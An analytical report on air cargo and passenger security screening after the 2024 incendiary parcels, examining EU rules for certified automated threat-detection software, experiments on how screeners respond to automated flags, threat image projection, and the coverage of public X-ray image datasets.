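The first public response to the 2024 fires came on 30 August, nearly six weeks after the fire in Leipzig, when German agencies warned logistics and aviation companies about incendiary parcels that private individuals had sent from several European countries (DW's *Germany warns over incendiary devices in freight* (2024)). The agencies had known of the problem for several weeks and thought more such parcels might be in circulation.

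The United States, Canada and Australia then tightened their rules on senders. Air Cargo News reported that they now accepted cargo on passenger aircraft from 55 European and former Soviet countries only if the shipper had an established business relationship with the forwarder (the company that arranges transport) or, where an approval scheme existed, was an approved shipper. The three countries also asked for extra security details. The head of the US Airforwarders Association said the additions to advance screening were not surprising but had proved "more complex than anticipated", because airlines had to provide information that forwarders held.

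These limits would not have stopped the parcels that burned, which travelled on cargo aircraft and trucks within Europe. They make more sense as protection against a possible later attack. Security officials thought the British-bound parcels were a test run for getting devices onto aircraft to North America, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in AirlineGeeks' *European Officials Investigate Air Shipments of Incendiary Devices*.

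### Whether such rules only list the last attack

The cartridge ban was weak because it named the goods used in the previous attack, and attackers can disguise a device as something else. The 2024 parcels were not printers, so a ban on large toner cartridges did not affect them. Adding the goods used in 2024 to the list would have the same weakness, and it would burden everyone who sends such goods honestly.

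A ban is still useful in the first few weeks. More devices of the same design may already be in the post, as the German agencies feared in 2024, and staff can enforce a ban the same day without new equipment. It becomes harder to justify once the immediate danger has passed, because screeners still spend time enforcing it. An auditor should check whether each ban has an expiry date and whether anyone has reviewed it.

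Much of this criticism doesn't apply to controls on senders and shipments, because they don't depend on recognising the device. A rule that refuses parcels from unknown senders works the same way against an explosive, an incendiary or something nobody has thought of. A statistical system that scores shipments for risk could give a higher score to a new sender and an unusual route, whatever is in the box.

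A data rule can select a parcel without recognising the device inside, however, and unless the parcel is refused, an inspector still has to recognise the device. If the rule picks out 80% of dangerous parcels and inspection finds the devices in half of those (both figures are invented), the two steps together catch 40%. Refusing the selected parcels avoids the second step but turns away many honest people who send a parcel once a year.

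Sender controls also depend on knowing who the sender is. According to the indictment, as reported by BNS, the man who posted the four parcels used false identity details, so a check of names against a watchlist could easily have passed him. A requirement for an established business relationship is harder to meet with a false name alone, because the sender needs a history. But even a genuine history can mislead. The prosecutors say that the organisers recruited people for separate small tasks, most often people in difficult social circumstances, and such a person may have no record that would worry a courier.

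Sender rules, like the cartridge ban, address only threats that arrive as parcels. In August 2026 police at Leipzig airport used a robot to defuse a drone carrying explosives near a Ukrainian cargo plane. AFP's *Germany says Russia 'responsible' for airport drone incident, to close Russian consulate* (2026) reports that the German government blamed Moscow, which denies German accusations of sabotage. No control on parcels or senders would have affected that attack, although cargo screening exists to protect that kind of aircraft.

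## Europe's certified software for prohibited items

Nobody has published whether a person looked at the X-ray images of the parcels that burned in 2024. At European passenger checkpoints, airports have been able since April 2023 to use automated prohibited items detection software (APIDS) to analyse images of cabin bags, and the law no longer requires a person to look at every bag. Nearly all of this software is built on deep learning. In 2026, two companies' products appeared on Europe's list of tested software, and Frankfurt Airport announced that it was using APIDS on more than 50 scanners.

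### What the 2023 rules changed

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from an ordinary X-ray machine. For an explosives detection system (EDS), either a screener must view each image or APIDS software must analyse it. The software option is the legal basis for alarm-only screening of cabin bags.

The regulation allows airports to use the software only together with an EDS, so a bag can go through without anyone seeing its image only if neither system raises an alarm and the bag isn't selected at random.

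Staff must resolve every alarm. After an APIDS alarm, the screener must be satisfied that no prohibited article will get through. After an EDS alarm, staff must screen the bag again by another method. However, if the EDS machine was installed before July 2023 and is used without APIDS, a screener can settle a clear case without a second method. An airport that adds APIDS to an older scanner loses that exception, so each false explosives alarm can take more work to resolve than before.

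The pairing also depends on how passengers pack. Scanners that meet the C3 standard can examine bags with laptops and liquids inside, but passengers must take some items out for scanners that meet only C1 or C2. A screener who views every image can notice a laptop that should have been removed. If nobody views the image, the airport needs another way to detect it, and some manufacturers told CASRA in 2023 that they had a solution or were planning one.

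### Which items the software has to find

The published regulation requires only that the software detect "prohibited items contained in baggage or other consignments". The performance requirements are in the Commission's unpublished decision on equipment, so outsiders can't see which items Standard 1 covers, how often the software must find them, or how many false alarms it may raise.

The list of items passengers may not carry is public. The *Assessment Report on the Relevance of the Existing Detection Requirements*, which a group of contractors including CASRA wrote for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) in 2024, reproduces it. The list for cabin bags has six headings: guns and other devices that fire projectiles, stunning devices, sharp objects, workmen's tools, blunt instruments, and explosives and incendiaries. Most of the headings are broadly worded, with examples. The list for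 hold baggage covers only explosives and incendiaries.

Manufacturers publish their own categories. Smiths Detection's *APIDS* page lists firearms, knives and scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects. These are marketing categories, and the tested ones may be broader or narrower. They also don't exactly match the six legal headings. For example, the law bans knives with blades longer than 6 cm, so software that detects knives regardless of blade length will also flag some that passengers are allowed to carry.

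An auditor with access to the unpublished decision could check each entry on the legal list for a matching test category. Any entry without one is a specification gap, which may not have mattered much when a screener looked at every bag.

### What a Standard 1 result covers

Laboratories test APIDS software under the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). On 28 July 2026 ECAC listed two products, both at Standard 1.

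| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanners | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX and CTiX Model S |
| Earliest date shown | 7 January 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| Software versions | 1 | 2 |
| Tray models | 3 | 6 |

The result is valid only for the listed configuration, which includes the software version, the trays and a document on how staff are to use the system. Trays are probably included because they appear in the image of every bag. An inspector can check all of this at a checkpoint in a few minutes. The check would be worth doing because after a software update or a new batch of trays, a lane could differ from what the laboratory tested. Not every change requires a full retest. In May 2026 the group that manages the process endorsed a change to the Smiths configuration as not affecting detection, but the list does not give the evidence for that.

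Both companies announced that they had received "ECAC certification", although ECAC states that its evaluation is not a certification. A listing does make a product automatically eligible for the EU Stamp. The 2023 regulation added APIDS to the equipment that airports may generally install only if it has that stamp or has one pending.

The laboratory result also does not show how well the software works at a particular airport. Some manufacturers told CASRA that they test their software on site with prohibited items after installing it. Others were confident that it would run as intended, so they did no specific tests. National authorities could run their own tests, but the European Commission's *2024 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) found that authorities in some countries had not carried out tests in all the areas where the rules require them.

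### The planned higher standards

The regulation provides for three APIDS standards, which Smiths Detection described in SecurityWorldMarket's *New technological advancements in luggage screening powered by AI* (2023). Each higher standard requires the software to detect more and, in return, lowers the share of bags that must go to a person at random. Standard 3 would allow alarm-only screening, with 10% of bags picked at random, on scanners that meet a future explosives standard called C4. The article doesn't give the random share for Standards 1 and 2, but both should be above 10% if the share falls with each higher standard.

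Progress has been slower than Smiths expected. In November 2023 laboratories were already testing for Standard 1, and the company thought Standard 2 results would probably follow within months of the first Standard 1 results. The earliest date on the current list is more than two years later, and as of July 2026 no product was listed at Standard 2. Limited laboratory capacity may be one reason. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026) postponed a deadline for upgrading trace detectors by at least a year because ECAC's laboratories had not finished testing the new software.

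Reducing random checks as detection improves makes sense for listed items, because software that misses fewer knives needs less human backup. But better knife detection doesn't help find an unlisted item that the software was never trained to detect. Only people might notice that item, and with fewer random checks they will look at fewer bags.

### Software that assists and software that decides

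The same checkpoint software can frame suspicious objects while a screener still views every image, or it can determine which images the screener sees. In the second role, a screener may never see the image of a bag with no frame. Smiths Detection sells a non-approved version called Pre-APIDS for the first role, partly to prepare screeners for the approved version. Both versions put frames around objects, so a visitor watching the screen might not be able to tell them apart.

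When the software only assists, a screener still views any image containing an unlisted item, although the software's frames may change how screeners search the rest of an image.

Frankfurt appears to use the software as an assistant. The trade magazine Passenger Terminal Today reported in January 2026 that APIDS was running on Smiths CT scanners in all of the airport's terminals, helping staff evaluate images while leaving the final decisions to them. That could also describe alarm-only screening, in which staff make the final decision on every flagged bag. The German interior ministry, working with the federal police, set the certification requirements. Frankfurt's announcement came more than two months before the earliest date on ECAC's entry for Smiths.

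The Netherlands had begun approving such software earlier. In October 2024, Smiths Detection (2024) announced that its software was the first to receive approval from the Dutch counter-terrorism coordinator. SeeTrue received its Dutch certification in April 2025. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the Dutch research organisation TNO had tested the Smiths software against EU Standard 1 and some additional national requirements. A Dutch approval "to Standard 1" may therefore cover more than an ECAC listing at the same standard, and an auditor comparing two airports would need to know which of the two each airport relies on.

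According to SeeTrue (2026), some airports already use its certified software to screen cabin bags on an alarm-only basis. The company's chief executive said these airports had seen "immediate gains in throughput and operational efficiency", but he did not name them or give the share of bags they pick at random. Smiths said its own listing in April "clears the way" for alarm-only screening (Smiths Detection (2026)), which suggests that its customers were still preparing for it.

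In July 2026, Maastricht Aachen Airport became the first airport to put an AI-driven system for hold baggage into use, Passenger Terminal Today reported. This is not an example of APIDS in use. Alarm-only screening of hold baggage relies on explosives detection and is much older than APIDS.

### What happens to an unlisted item

Suppose a dangerous object is on neither system's list. Its bag may still raise an alarm for some other reason, such as a bottle that resembles an explosive or a metal strip that resembles a knife. If this happens with probability f, and staff view a random share r of the remaining bags, the chance that a person sees the image is

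f + (1 − f)r

With invented values of f = 0.15 and r = 0.10, the chance that a screener sees the image is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.235. If a screener who sees the image spots the object 70% of the time, also an invented figure, the chance of detection is 0.235 × 0.70, or about 16%, compared with 70% when screeners viewed every image.

| Invented case | Person sees the image | Object detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
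| Screeners view every image | 100% | 70% |
| f = 15%, r = 40% | 49% | 34% |
| f = 15%, r = 10% | 23.5% | 16% |
| f = 5%, r = 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| f = 40%, because the object looks a bit like a listed one, r = 10% | 46% | 32% |

The 70% may well be too high, since screeners also learn from lists and examples and may not recognise something new. But whatever the true figure, with these values of f and r, alarm-only screening reduces it by about three-quarters. Better training cannot make up for this, because even a screener who never missed anything would find only 23.5% of these objects.

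False alarms give some accidental protection against the unlisted object. Cutting them from 15% to 5% helps passengers and staff and improves the software's results on every published measure, but it also lowers the chance of finding the object from 16% to 10%.

The same formula gives the reduction in screeners' workload. If f is also the false alarm rate for ordinary bags, screeners view 23.5% of all images. When an airport reports the percentage reduction in images its staff view, an auditor can use that figure as a rough estimate of the percentage of unlisted objects that no screener will see, without access to any secret standard. The estimate is too high for objects that resemble a listed class and too low for objects in unusually plain bags.

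EASA's contractors point out that screeners have no duty to search for dangerous goods that are not on the security list, such as some corrosive or flammable products, but can stop any they happen to notice. EASA's *Assessments Performed, Conclusions and Recommendations* (May 2025), a later report in the same project, adds that existing equipment could be extended to detect some of these goods. Until that happens, alarm-only screening will reduce the number that screeners find by chance.

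### Random images as a measurement

Random selection may be more useful as a source of evidence than as a safeguard. It is usually presented as a safeguard, but at 10% it's a fairly weak one. Auditors normally know nothing about the bags that raise no alarm, and checking a random sample of them shows what the software is letting through.

For example, if screeners view 10% of unflagged bags and spot 70% of the dangerous items in those bags, they find 7% of the dangerous items in all unflagged bags. Three finds in a month would then imply about 43 such items, 40 of which nobody found. With only three finds, the estimate is very rough, and the true number could plausibly be from about 9 to 125. Data from a full year or from many airports would make the estimate much more precise.

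This works only if staff record that the image was randomly chosen and what they found in it, rather than just confiscating the item. The software also has to choose the bags, because a supervisor will tend to pick them at quiet moments. If the screen marks an image as random, the screener knows that the software found nothing and may look less carefully. Covert testers could check whether screeners do this by having some test bags appear among the random images.

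An item that screeners keep finding in random images is a good candidate for the next version of the list. The public rules do not show whether anyone collects these finds across Europe.

### The case for automation

Manufacturers mainly argue that software is more consistent than people because it does not get tired towards the end of a shift. In SecurityWorldMarket's article, Smiths added that it reduces the threat from insiders and had outperformed human analysts in trials. The company also promises faster lanes, fewer images for each screener and relief for airports that are short of staff. These benefits are substantial, because long queues are a security problem and a screener who sees a quarter as many images can spend longer on each.

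The gain for listed items could be large. For example, the same invented screener might work with software that flags 90% of listed items. This example assumes that staff find whatever caused each alarm and that, when staff view every image, the screener's misses are unrelated to the software's.

| Way of working (invented figures) | Listed item detected | Unlisted item detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
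| Screener alone | 70% | 70% |
| Software assists and the screener views every image | 97% | 70% |
| Alarm-only, with f = 15% and r = 10% | 92% | 16% |

On these figures, alarm-only screening finds more dangerous items overall than a screener working alone, as long as fewer than about 29% of those items are unlisted. The unlisted share is likely to be small among passengers who have forgotten a knife in their bag. But an attacker who has studied the list can choose an unlisted item, so the average over all passengers is a poor guide to that threat. Assisted screening finds the most listed items and as many unlisted ones as a screener working alone, but it saves little labour because staff still view every image.

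Smiths also argues that alarm-only screening has proved itself in hold baggage and should work equally well at the checkpoint. EASA's contractors explain that the hold is easier because passengers can't reach their bags during the flight. Guns and knives there are no threat, so the software has to find only explosive devices. A cabin system has to deal with all six headings, several of which depend on what a person could do with an object. In July 2024, the same contractors called it premature to rely solely on machine vision. They were writing mainly about body scanners, and the software has improved since. But their concern that a model may raise no alarm for a threat it was not trained on also applies to bags, and better accuracy on listed items does not remove it.

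The claim about updates is partly right. Smiths told Bahic, in *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, that it had used software alone to bring hold baggage scanners installed in 2013 up to newer explosives standards. Nuctech, a Chinese manufacturer, said it could respond to emerging threats within weeks. But Smiths also acknowledged that nobody can change a certified algorithm without recertification. An update for a new threat may therefore have to wait for a laboratory slot. CASRA suggested that common image formats would help, because laboratories could then test new versions on recorded scans instead of running real bags and weapons through each scanner. The laboratories would have to keep those scans secret from manufacturers, who could otherwise tune their software to the test.

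Human screeners can be prepared for a new threat faster than software can, because a supervisor can describe it to them at the start of a shift. Under alarm-only screening, this helps only with the images they see.

### Gun parts and printed guns

Every manufacturer claims that its systems cover firearms, so firearms are a good test of how much a category name leaves out. On 26 February 2026 the EU released *From Data to Detection*, a study by Tech4Tracing, an organisation that develops tools for identifying weapons and ammunition. According to the EU Global Threats programme, the study's main finding is that a shortage of training images still limits these systems.

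The law bans gun parts, for example, but images of them are scarce. Many are small and look nothing like a whole gun. Traffickers are also using more polymer and aluminium weapons, some of them 3D-printed, and these look different from conventional weapons on a scanner.

Six of the ten companies in CASRA's survey had already said in 2023 that their products could detect firearm parts and plastic or 3D-printed handguns, but none gave a separate detection rate for these items. A single rate for "guns" can hide large differences between types. In a hypothetical test with 90 conventional guns and 10 printed ones, software that found 95% of the conventional guns but only 40% of the printed ones would still have an overall detection rate of 89.5%. Smiths gave CASRA no figure for its detection rate, saying only that it was high and at least comparable to that of human operators.

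An ECAC listing now provides some independent verification for two products, but the test items are secret, so a buyer can't tell from the listing whether the tests included printed guns or loose parts. National authorities can find out, and they could ask for results by subtype, with the number of test items in each, and treat a subtype with only two or three examples as untested.

The study recommends that specialists in firearms trafficking help keep the certification tests up to date with what officers seize. It also calls for a coordinated European reference library of X-ray and other sensor images, for both training and testing, to replace separately funded projects. Tech4Tracing has some interest in the outcome, because it coordinates an EU project that produces detection software for weapons and ammunition, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *AAAM2* page. The shared library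 is still a sensible idea, because each company has the fewest images of rare items, and pooling them would help everyone.

The managers of a shared library would have to keep a separate set of images secret for testing. If developers could train on the test images, a good result might only show that the software had memorised them. Products trained on different images tend to miss different things, but if all of them learned from one library, an item missing from it could get past every airport in Europe.

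### The AI Act and training data

The EU AI Act's rules on training data are directly relevant to this problem, but they apply to security scanners only indirectly. As adopted in 2024, the Act puts the EU's aviation security regulation in a group of older product laws that keep their own approval systems. Most of the Act's duties on developers do not apply to AI systems covered by these laws. Under Article 102, the EU only has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for the equipment.

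One of those requirements is that training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the Commission wrote this into the APIDS standards, a manufacturer would have to show that its images covered loose parts and printed guns as well as complete pistols, and an authority could refuse a product that had only a handful of images of those parts and printed guns. But the Commission only has to take the requirement into account, not apply it, and it could decide that the existing detection tests are enough. The published APIDS rules date from 2023, before the Act. If the Commission changes the detailed requirements in its unpublished decision, outsiders may not be able to tell whether manufacturers have to prove anything about their training data.

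## Experiments with screeners who work alongside automated flags

The invented figures for assisted screening were based on the assumption that a person who finds 70% of unlisted items without software will still find 70% with it. People who defend a narrow flagging rule usually rely on the same assumption when they say that a screener will catch whatever the software ignores. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption by showing screeners X-ray images in which a red frame marks a possible threat and letting them make the decision.

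The two most useful experiments gave professional screeners an aid that flagged only explosives, not guns or knives, and missed a quarter of the bombs. Both times, experts placed the flagging frames by hand to imitate a scanner's software. The results therefore describe how people react to flags but don't measure the performance of any real product, with or without machine learning.

### Guns and knives outside the aid's rule

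Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners from one international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each screener judged 384 two-dimensional X-ray images, with up to 15 seconds for each. One image in eight contained a threat, with 16 showing a simulated bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife.

One group screened images of electronics in separate trays without an aid, and a second group screened the same kind of image with the aid. A third group had the aid but saw bags with the electronics still inside, which are harder to read. The aid flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and 34 harmless images. It never flagged an image with a gun or knife.

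Screeners found guns and knives about as well with the aid as without it. This supports the claim that a person will catch what the software does not flag, but the conditions were favourable. Although the software's list left out guns and knives, the screeners had trained on them. Also, 32 of the 338 unflagged images, about one in eleven, held a gun or knife, which gave screeners a good reason to keep looking.

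None of these experiments tested whether an aid changes how often screeners find threats that are new to both them and the software, which is the case that matters most for a specification gap.

### Bombs that the aid missed

The results for bombs were much worse. Screeners with the aid missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues concluded that the screeners had relied too much on the absence of a flag.

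Some reliance on the aid was reasonable, because bombs appeared in 4.2% of all images but in only 4 of the 338 unflagged ones (1.2%). The absence of a frame was evidence that an image held no bomb, but it was not evidence about knives, which the aid ignored. A screener therefore has to rely on the missing frame when checking for bombs and disregard it when checking for knives, all within a few seconds.

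It is less clear how many of the misses the aid caused. In the tray group, screeners accepted 58% of the correct alarms and found 40% of the unflagged bombs, so their overall detection rate was

0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 ≈ 54%

The unaided group did worse than this, so it missed more than 46% of the bombs with no aid to rely on. Many of the unflagged bombs may have been hard to see. Separating this effect from reliance on the aid would require the unaided group's miss rate on the same four bomb images, which the paper doesn't give. Screeners who saw packed bags were also less willing to reject anything. They rejected 3% of the harmless unflagged images, compared with 9% in the tray group, which probably explains part of the rise in misses from 60% to 82%.

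A later experiment gave a better result. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 images, 24% of which contained a threat, and the aid again flagged three-quarters of the bombs. Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they found every flagged bomb, they must also have found at least 60% of the unflagged ones, since (90% − 75%) / 25% = 60%.

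Several differences could explain the improvement. The bombs in the 2022 images showed fewer of the parts that screeners learn to recognise. Bombs were also about three times as common in the 2025 images, and 60% of the frames were correct, compared with 26% in 2022. The two experiments can't show which of these mattered most.

### Stopping after a first find

People who find one target often miss a second one in the same image, especially one of a different kind. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff explains in Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* that the first find primes the mind for similar objects. A radiologist who has just found a tumour, for example, may see another tumour but overlook a broken bone.

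A frame in the wrong place could have a similar effect. The 2025 experiment tested this by giving each group of screeners 32 false explosives alarms and varying which bags they appeared on. One group had them all on harmless bags, another had them all on bags that held a gun or knife outside the frame, and the third had half of each.

Screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless bags found the most knives, by about eight percentage points. The effect on guns was smaller. In the second group, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame, so if those frames caused the whole loss, detection in those images fell by about 16 points. But the third group had half as many misplaced frames and did no better, so the effect may have extended to other images. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a mixture of errors is harder to adapt to than a single kind.

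The loss could be smaller at an airport, because the experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener clicked on it. A screener who rejected the bag because of the frame was scored as having missed the knife, although a hand search might have found it. The loss could also be larger, because the instructions had warned the screeners about misplaced frames and threats were far more common than in real bags. The experiment had no unaided group, so it compares different kinds of error and doesn't show the total effect of having an aid.

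It also does not establish that screeners stopped searching early. Response times did not differ between the groups, though time spent examining the frame could have hidden a shorter search elsewhere. Eye-tracking could settle this. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) describes an eye-tracking test with software that highlights guns and knives. The test is meant to measure whether screeners do worse when the software misses a threat and whether they pay less attention overall. CASRA promised to share the results after analysing the data, but does not appear to have published them.

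### Why people miss rare threats

Screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare, with or without software. Suppose a suspicious shape is 20 times as likely to appear in a dangerous bag as in a harmless one. If one bag in ten is dangerous, the odds are about 2 to 1 that a bag with this shape is dangerous. If only one in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds are about 500 to 1 that a bag with this shape is harmless. A screener who tries to be right as often as possible will reject the bag in the first case and pass it in the second, although the image is the same.

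When people expect to find nothing, they may also stop searching sooner or look in the wrong places. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to prevent this, following work by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and others. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Adding a second searcher had mixed results. Earlier research had found the effect in TSA officers as well as students.

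Adding more targets did help. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one in ten displays. Students found more of the ordinary Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays with known targets and told them afterwards where each target was.

A second experiment, with 160 students, used two rare letters, T and O. For 67 of the students, every extra display contained the same letter. They became better at finding that letter, but no better at finding the other one. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, the extra targets did not make students search more thoroughly. They looked at about 17 of the 24 items with or without the extra targets, but looked first at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had inserted most often.

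The participants were students searching for letters on a blank screen, not trained screeners searching bags, so the result may not apply to baggage screening. But it is a reason not to assume that practice with listed threats makes people more alert to everything else.

### Threat image projection and its library

Many airports already insert extra targets into screeners' work through threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it inserted one. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance, and in the EU, screeners who score too low must have more training.

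Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million threat images that a threat image projection (TIP) system showed to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The system inserted a threat into 2.9% of bags. In 1,184 covert tests with real items, a TIP score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of passing. TIP therefore measures a relevant skill, although screeners found only 79% of the covert test items, a lower rate than for the inserted images.

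The comparison provides little evidence about how well screeners detect unlisted threats, because the airport chose its covert test items from the same categories as the TIP library. A screener could score well on both the covert tests and the TIP images and still be poor at recognising threats outside those categories.

The airport's two image libraries also had gaps in coverage. Each held about 1,000 images, but these showed only about 250 objects, each from four angles. At least 600 of the images in each library showed bombs, and guns and knives made up most of the rest. All other kinds of threat fell into the category "others", which had 48 to 144 images, or 12 to 36 objects. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year, so an image could stay in the library for up to ten years.

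The average TIP score rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. A screener with the average 345 insertions per half-year would see about 2,760 in four years, or each of the 2,000 images fewer than two times on average, so few screeners can have memorised particular pictures. But if the two libraries held different objects, a screener would have seen each object five or six times.

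Some inserted threats are also recognisable as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged 34% to have a visible flaw, such as an object that seemed to pass through a shoe, or to show an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws can raise their scores without getting better at finding weapons.

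Where TIP runs alongside automated flags, an auditor should check whether the inserted threats have frames around them. If they always do, screeners practice accepting alarms but not finding threats the software missed.

### Three-dimensional images and unfamiliar threats

Screeners did worst in the 2022 experiment when the images were hard to read, which suggests that clearer images might reduce their dependence on the aid. CT lets a screener rotate the image and view it in slices. CASRA's *New study highlights the benefits of 3D imaging in hold baggage screening* (2025) reports that screeners detected more bombs with three-dimensional images than with conventional ones. According to CASRA (2026), the gain was especially valuable in cluttered bags and did not come simply from screeners being more willing to reject bags.

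Screeners can probably switch to CT without learning to read images from scratch. An earlier comparison, *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, found that skill with one type of image seemed to carry over to the other.

CT could also make screeners rely more on the software. CT scanners are likely to produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer explosives, so screeners would have more reason to trust an unflagged image. These comparisons of image types do not show whether clearer images or greater trust has the larger effect on how well screeners detect threats that the aid's rule does not cover.

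Training has limits too. Researchers at the University of Illinois tracked where people looked in X-ray images of bags containing knives, and concluded that new screeners need to see a variety of weapons and may need further training as unexpected ones appear. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes an experiment in which 31 security officers searched for prohibited items. They knew half of the items from training and had not seen the rest, which the researchers used as the harder half of the task. Repeating that experiment with an aid that flagged only the familiar items would come close to testing the argument for a narrow flagging rule, which is that screeners will find the items it leaves out.

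### When an aid improves the overall result

Automated aids help people find the threats the aids were designed to detect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2019) tested 118 screeners, comparing no aid with three aids of different reliability, and found that the aids improved performance. In *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially.

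People can also catch items that a good detector misses. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors with a contraband detection model on 33,819 images, using an expert's review as the standard. The inspectors found about 90% of the images that should have been rejected, and the model found 96%. The inspectors caught 339 that the model had cleared, and the model caught 840 that the inspectors had cleared. The model also wrongly rejected 20% of the harmless images, compared with 5% for the inspectors.

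The results list no item that both missed. If their misses were unrelated, there should be about 38 such items (339 × 840 / 7,448, where 7,448 is the number that both caught). The expert may have missed these items too, and threats outside everyone's experience are the most likely to be among them.

How much an aid helps depends on how screeners respond to its alarms. In the 2022 experiment, screeners could overrule the aid, and they ignored 42% of the correct alarms for trays and 54% of those for bags. They had seen many false alarms and often couldn't tell which alarms were correct.

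| Way of handling alarms | Bombs found, trays | Bombs found, bags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screeners could overrule the aid, as tested | 54% | 39% |
| Staff search only the flagged items | 75% | 75% |
| Staff search the flagged items and screeners check the rest | 85% | 80% |

These rates are calculated from the reported results. The last two rows assume that a search finds every bomb in a flagged tray or bag, and the last row also assumes that screeners still find the same share of unflagged bombs. Searching everything flagged would include every false alarm. False alarms occurred on about 9% of images without a bomb, and the screeners had correctly dismissed most of these alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommended searching every flagged bag, and European rules now require a second screening method after most explosives alarms.

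A full search of flagged bags would also reduce the harm from misplaced frames. But if staff test only the framed object and return the bag, a knife elsewhere in it can still get through. An auditor should watch what staff do after they find a cause for the alarm.

An aid is most likely to increase misses of unflagged items when its frames draw attention to the wrong part of the image and the other threat is hard to see. Whether the aid is still worthwhile depends on the size of the loss. In the earlier invented example, the aid raised detection of listed items from 70% to 97%. If it also lowered detection of unlisted items by eight percentage points, assisted screening would still find more dangerous items than unassisted screening unless more than about 77% of dangerous items were unlisted. This comparison applies only where a person views every image, unlike in the alarm-only mode that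 CATSA is testing for cabin bags in Canada.

An airport could measure the loss by having covert testers send the same unlisted but harmless items through lanes with the frames switched on and lanes with them switched off, with a screener viewing every image in both. About 290 tests in each kind of lane would give a roughly 50% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 62% in the share of items caught. A more reliable result would take nearly twice as many tests.

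## Public X-ray datasets and what they contain

Detection software, like a screener, learns what threats look like from a library of images. Manufacturers keep their libraries private, but academic researchers mostly train and compare detectors on about a dozen public collections, whose contents anyone can count. These collections show how coverage gaps arise, though a certified product may not have the same gaps, since its maker may have better images. An authority could run the same checks on the manufacturer's data.

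### Where the images come from

*SIXray* (Miao, Xie and colleagues, 2019) is the largest of the older collections, with 1,059,231 scans from several subway stations. Fewer than 1% of the scans contain a listed item. There are 3,961 examples of pliers but only 60 hammers, so few that the team left hammers out of its experiments. The collection has about one gun for every 340 scans, and three times as many guns as scissors. These figures seem implausible for ordinary subway passengers, so some of the guns may have been test items, or somebody may have selected the scans.

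The only prohibited items in OPIXray are knives and scissors. Software inserted them into scans of real backgrounds, according to *Occluded Prohibited Items Detection* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2020). An airport used such images to train its inspectors. HiXray labels only everyday objects, and its images come instead from daily inspections at an international airport, according to *Towards Real-world X-ray Security Inspection* (2021).

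The PIDray team put prepared items into the carry-on bags of travellers arriving for screening at airports, subway stations and railway stations. *PIDray* (2022) reports that the team used scanners from three manufacturers. *Towards Real-World Prohibited Item Detection* (2021), which introduced the dataset, counts more than 47,000 images with listed prohibited items.

Newer collections are larger or more detailed. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?*, list several that show each bag from two directions, as many human inspectors see it. The largest of these, LDXray, has 146,997 pairs of images but no guns or knives. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *STING-BEE*, released STCray, whose 46,642 scans include explosives and 3D-printed guns. They packed the bags themselves, following a written protocol, and spent about 3,109 hours packing, scanning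 and labelling. Wen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *OneFocus*, added MMXray, which includes some parcels. *XSeg* (2026) presents 98,644 images with each item outlined.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Source of the bags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIXray | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 have a labelled item | 6: gun, knife, wrench, pliers, scissors, hammer | Subway stations |
| OPIXray | 8,885 | 5: four kinds of knife, and scissors | Real scans with items inserted by software |
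| HiXray | 45,364 | 8: two kinds of portable charger, water, laptop, phone, tablet, cosmetics, non-metal lighter | Passengers at one airport |
| PIDray | 124,486, of which 47,677 have a labelled item | 12: gun, knife, wrench, pliers, scissors, hammer, handcuffs, baton, sprayer, power bank, lighter, bullet | Travellers' own bags with prepared items added |
| EDS | 14,219 | 10 everyday classes, including knives and scissors | Packages prepared by researchers, on three scanners |
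| 114Xray | More than 114,000, of which 58,000 have a labelled item | 12 | Varied scenes, with and without prohibited items |
| DvXray | About 16,000 pairs, of which some 5,000 have a labelled item | 15, including firearms and knives | Two views of each bag |
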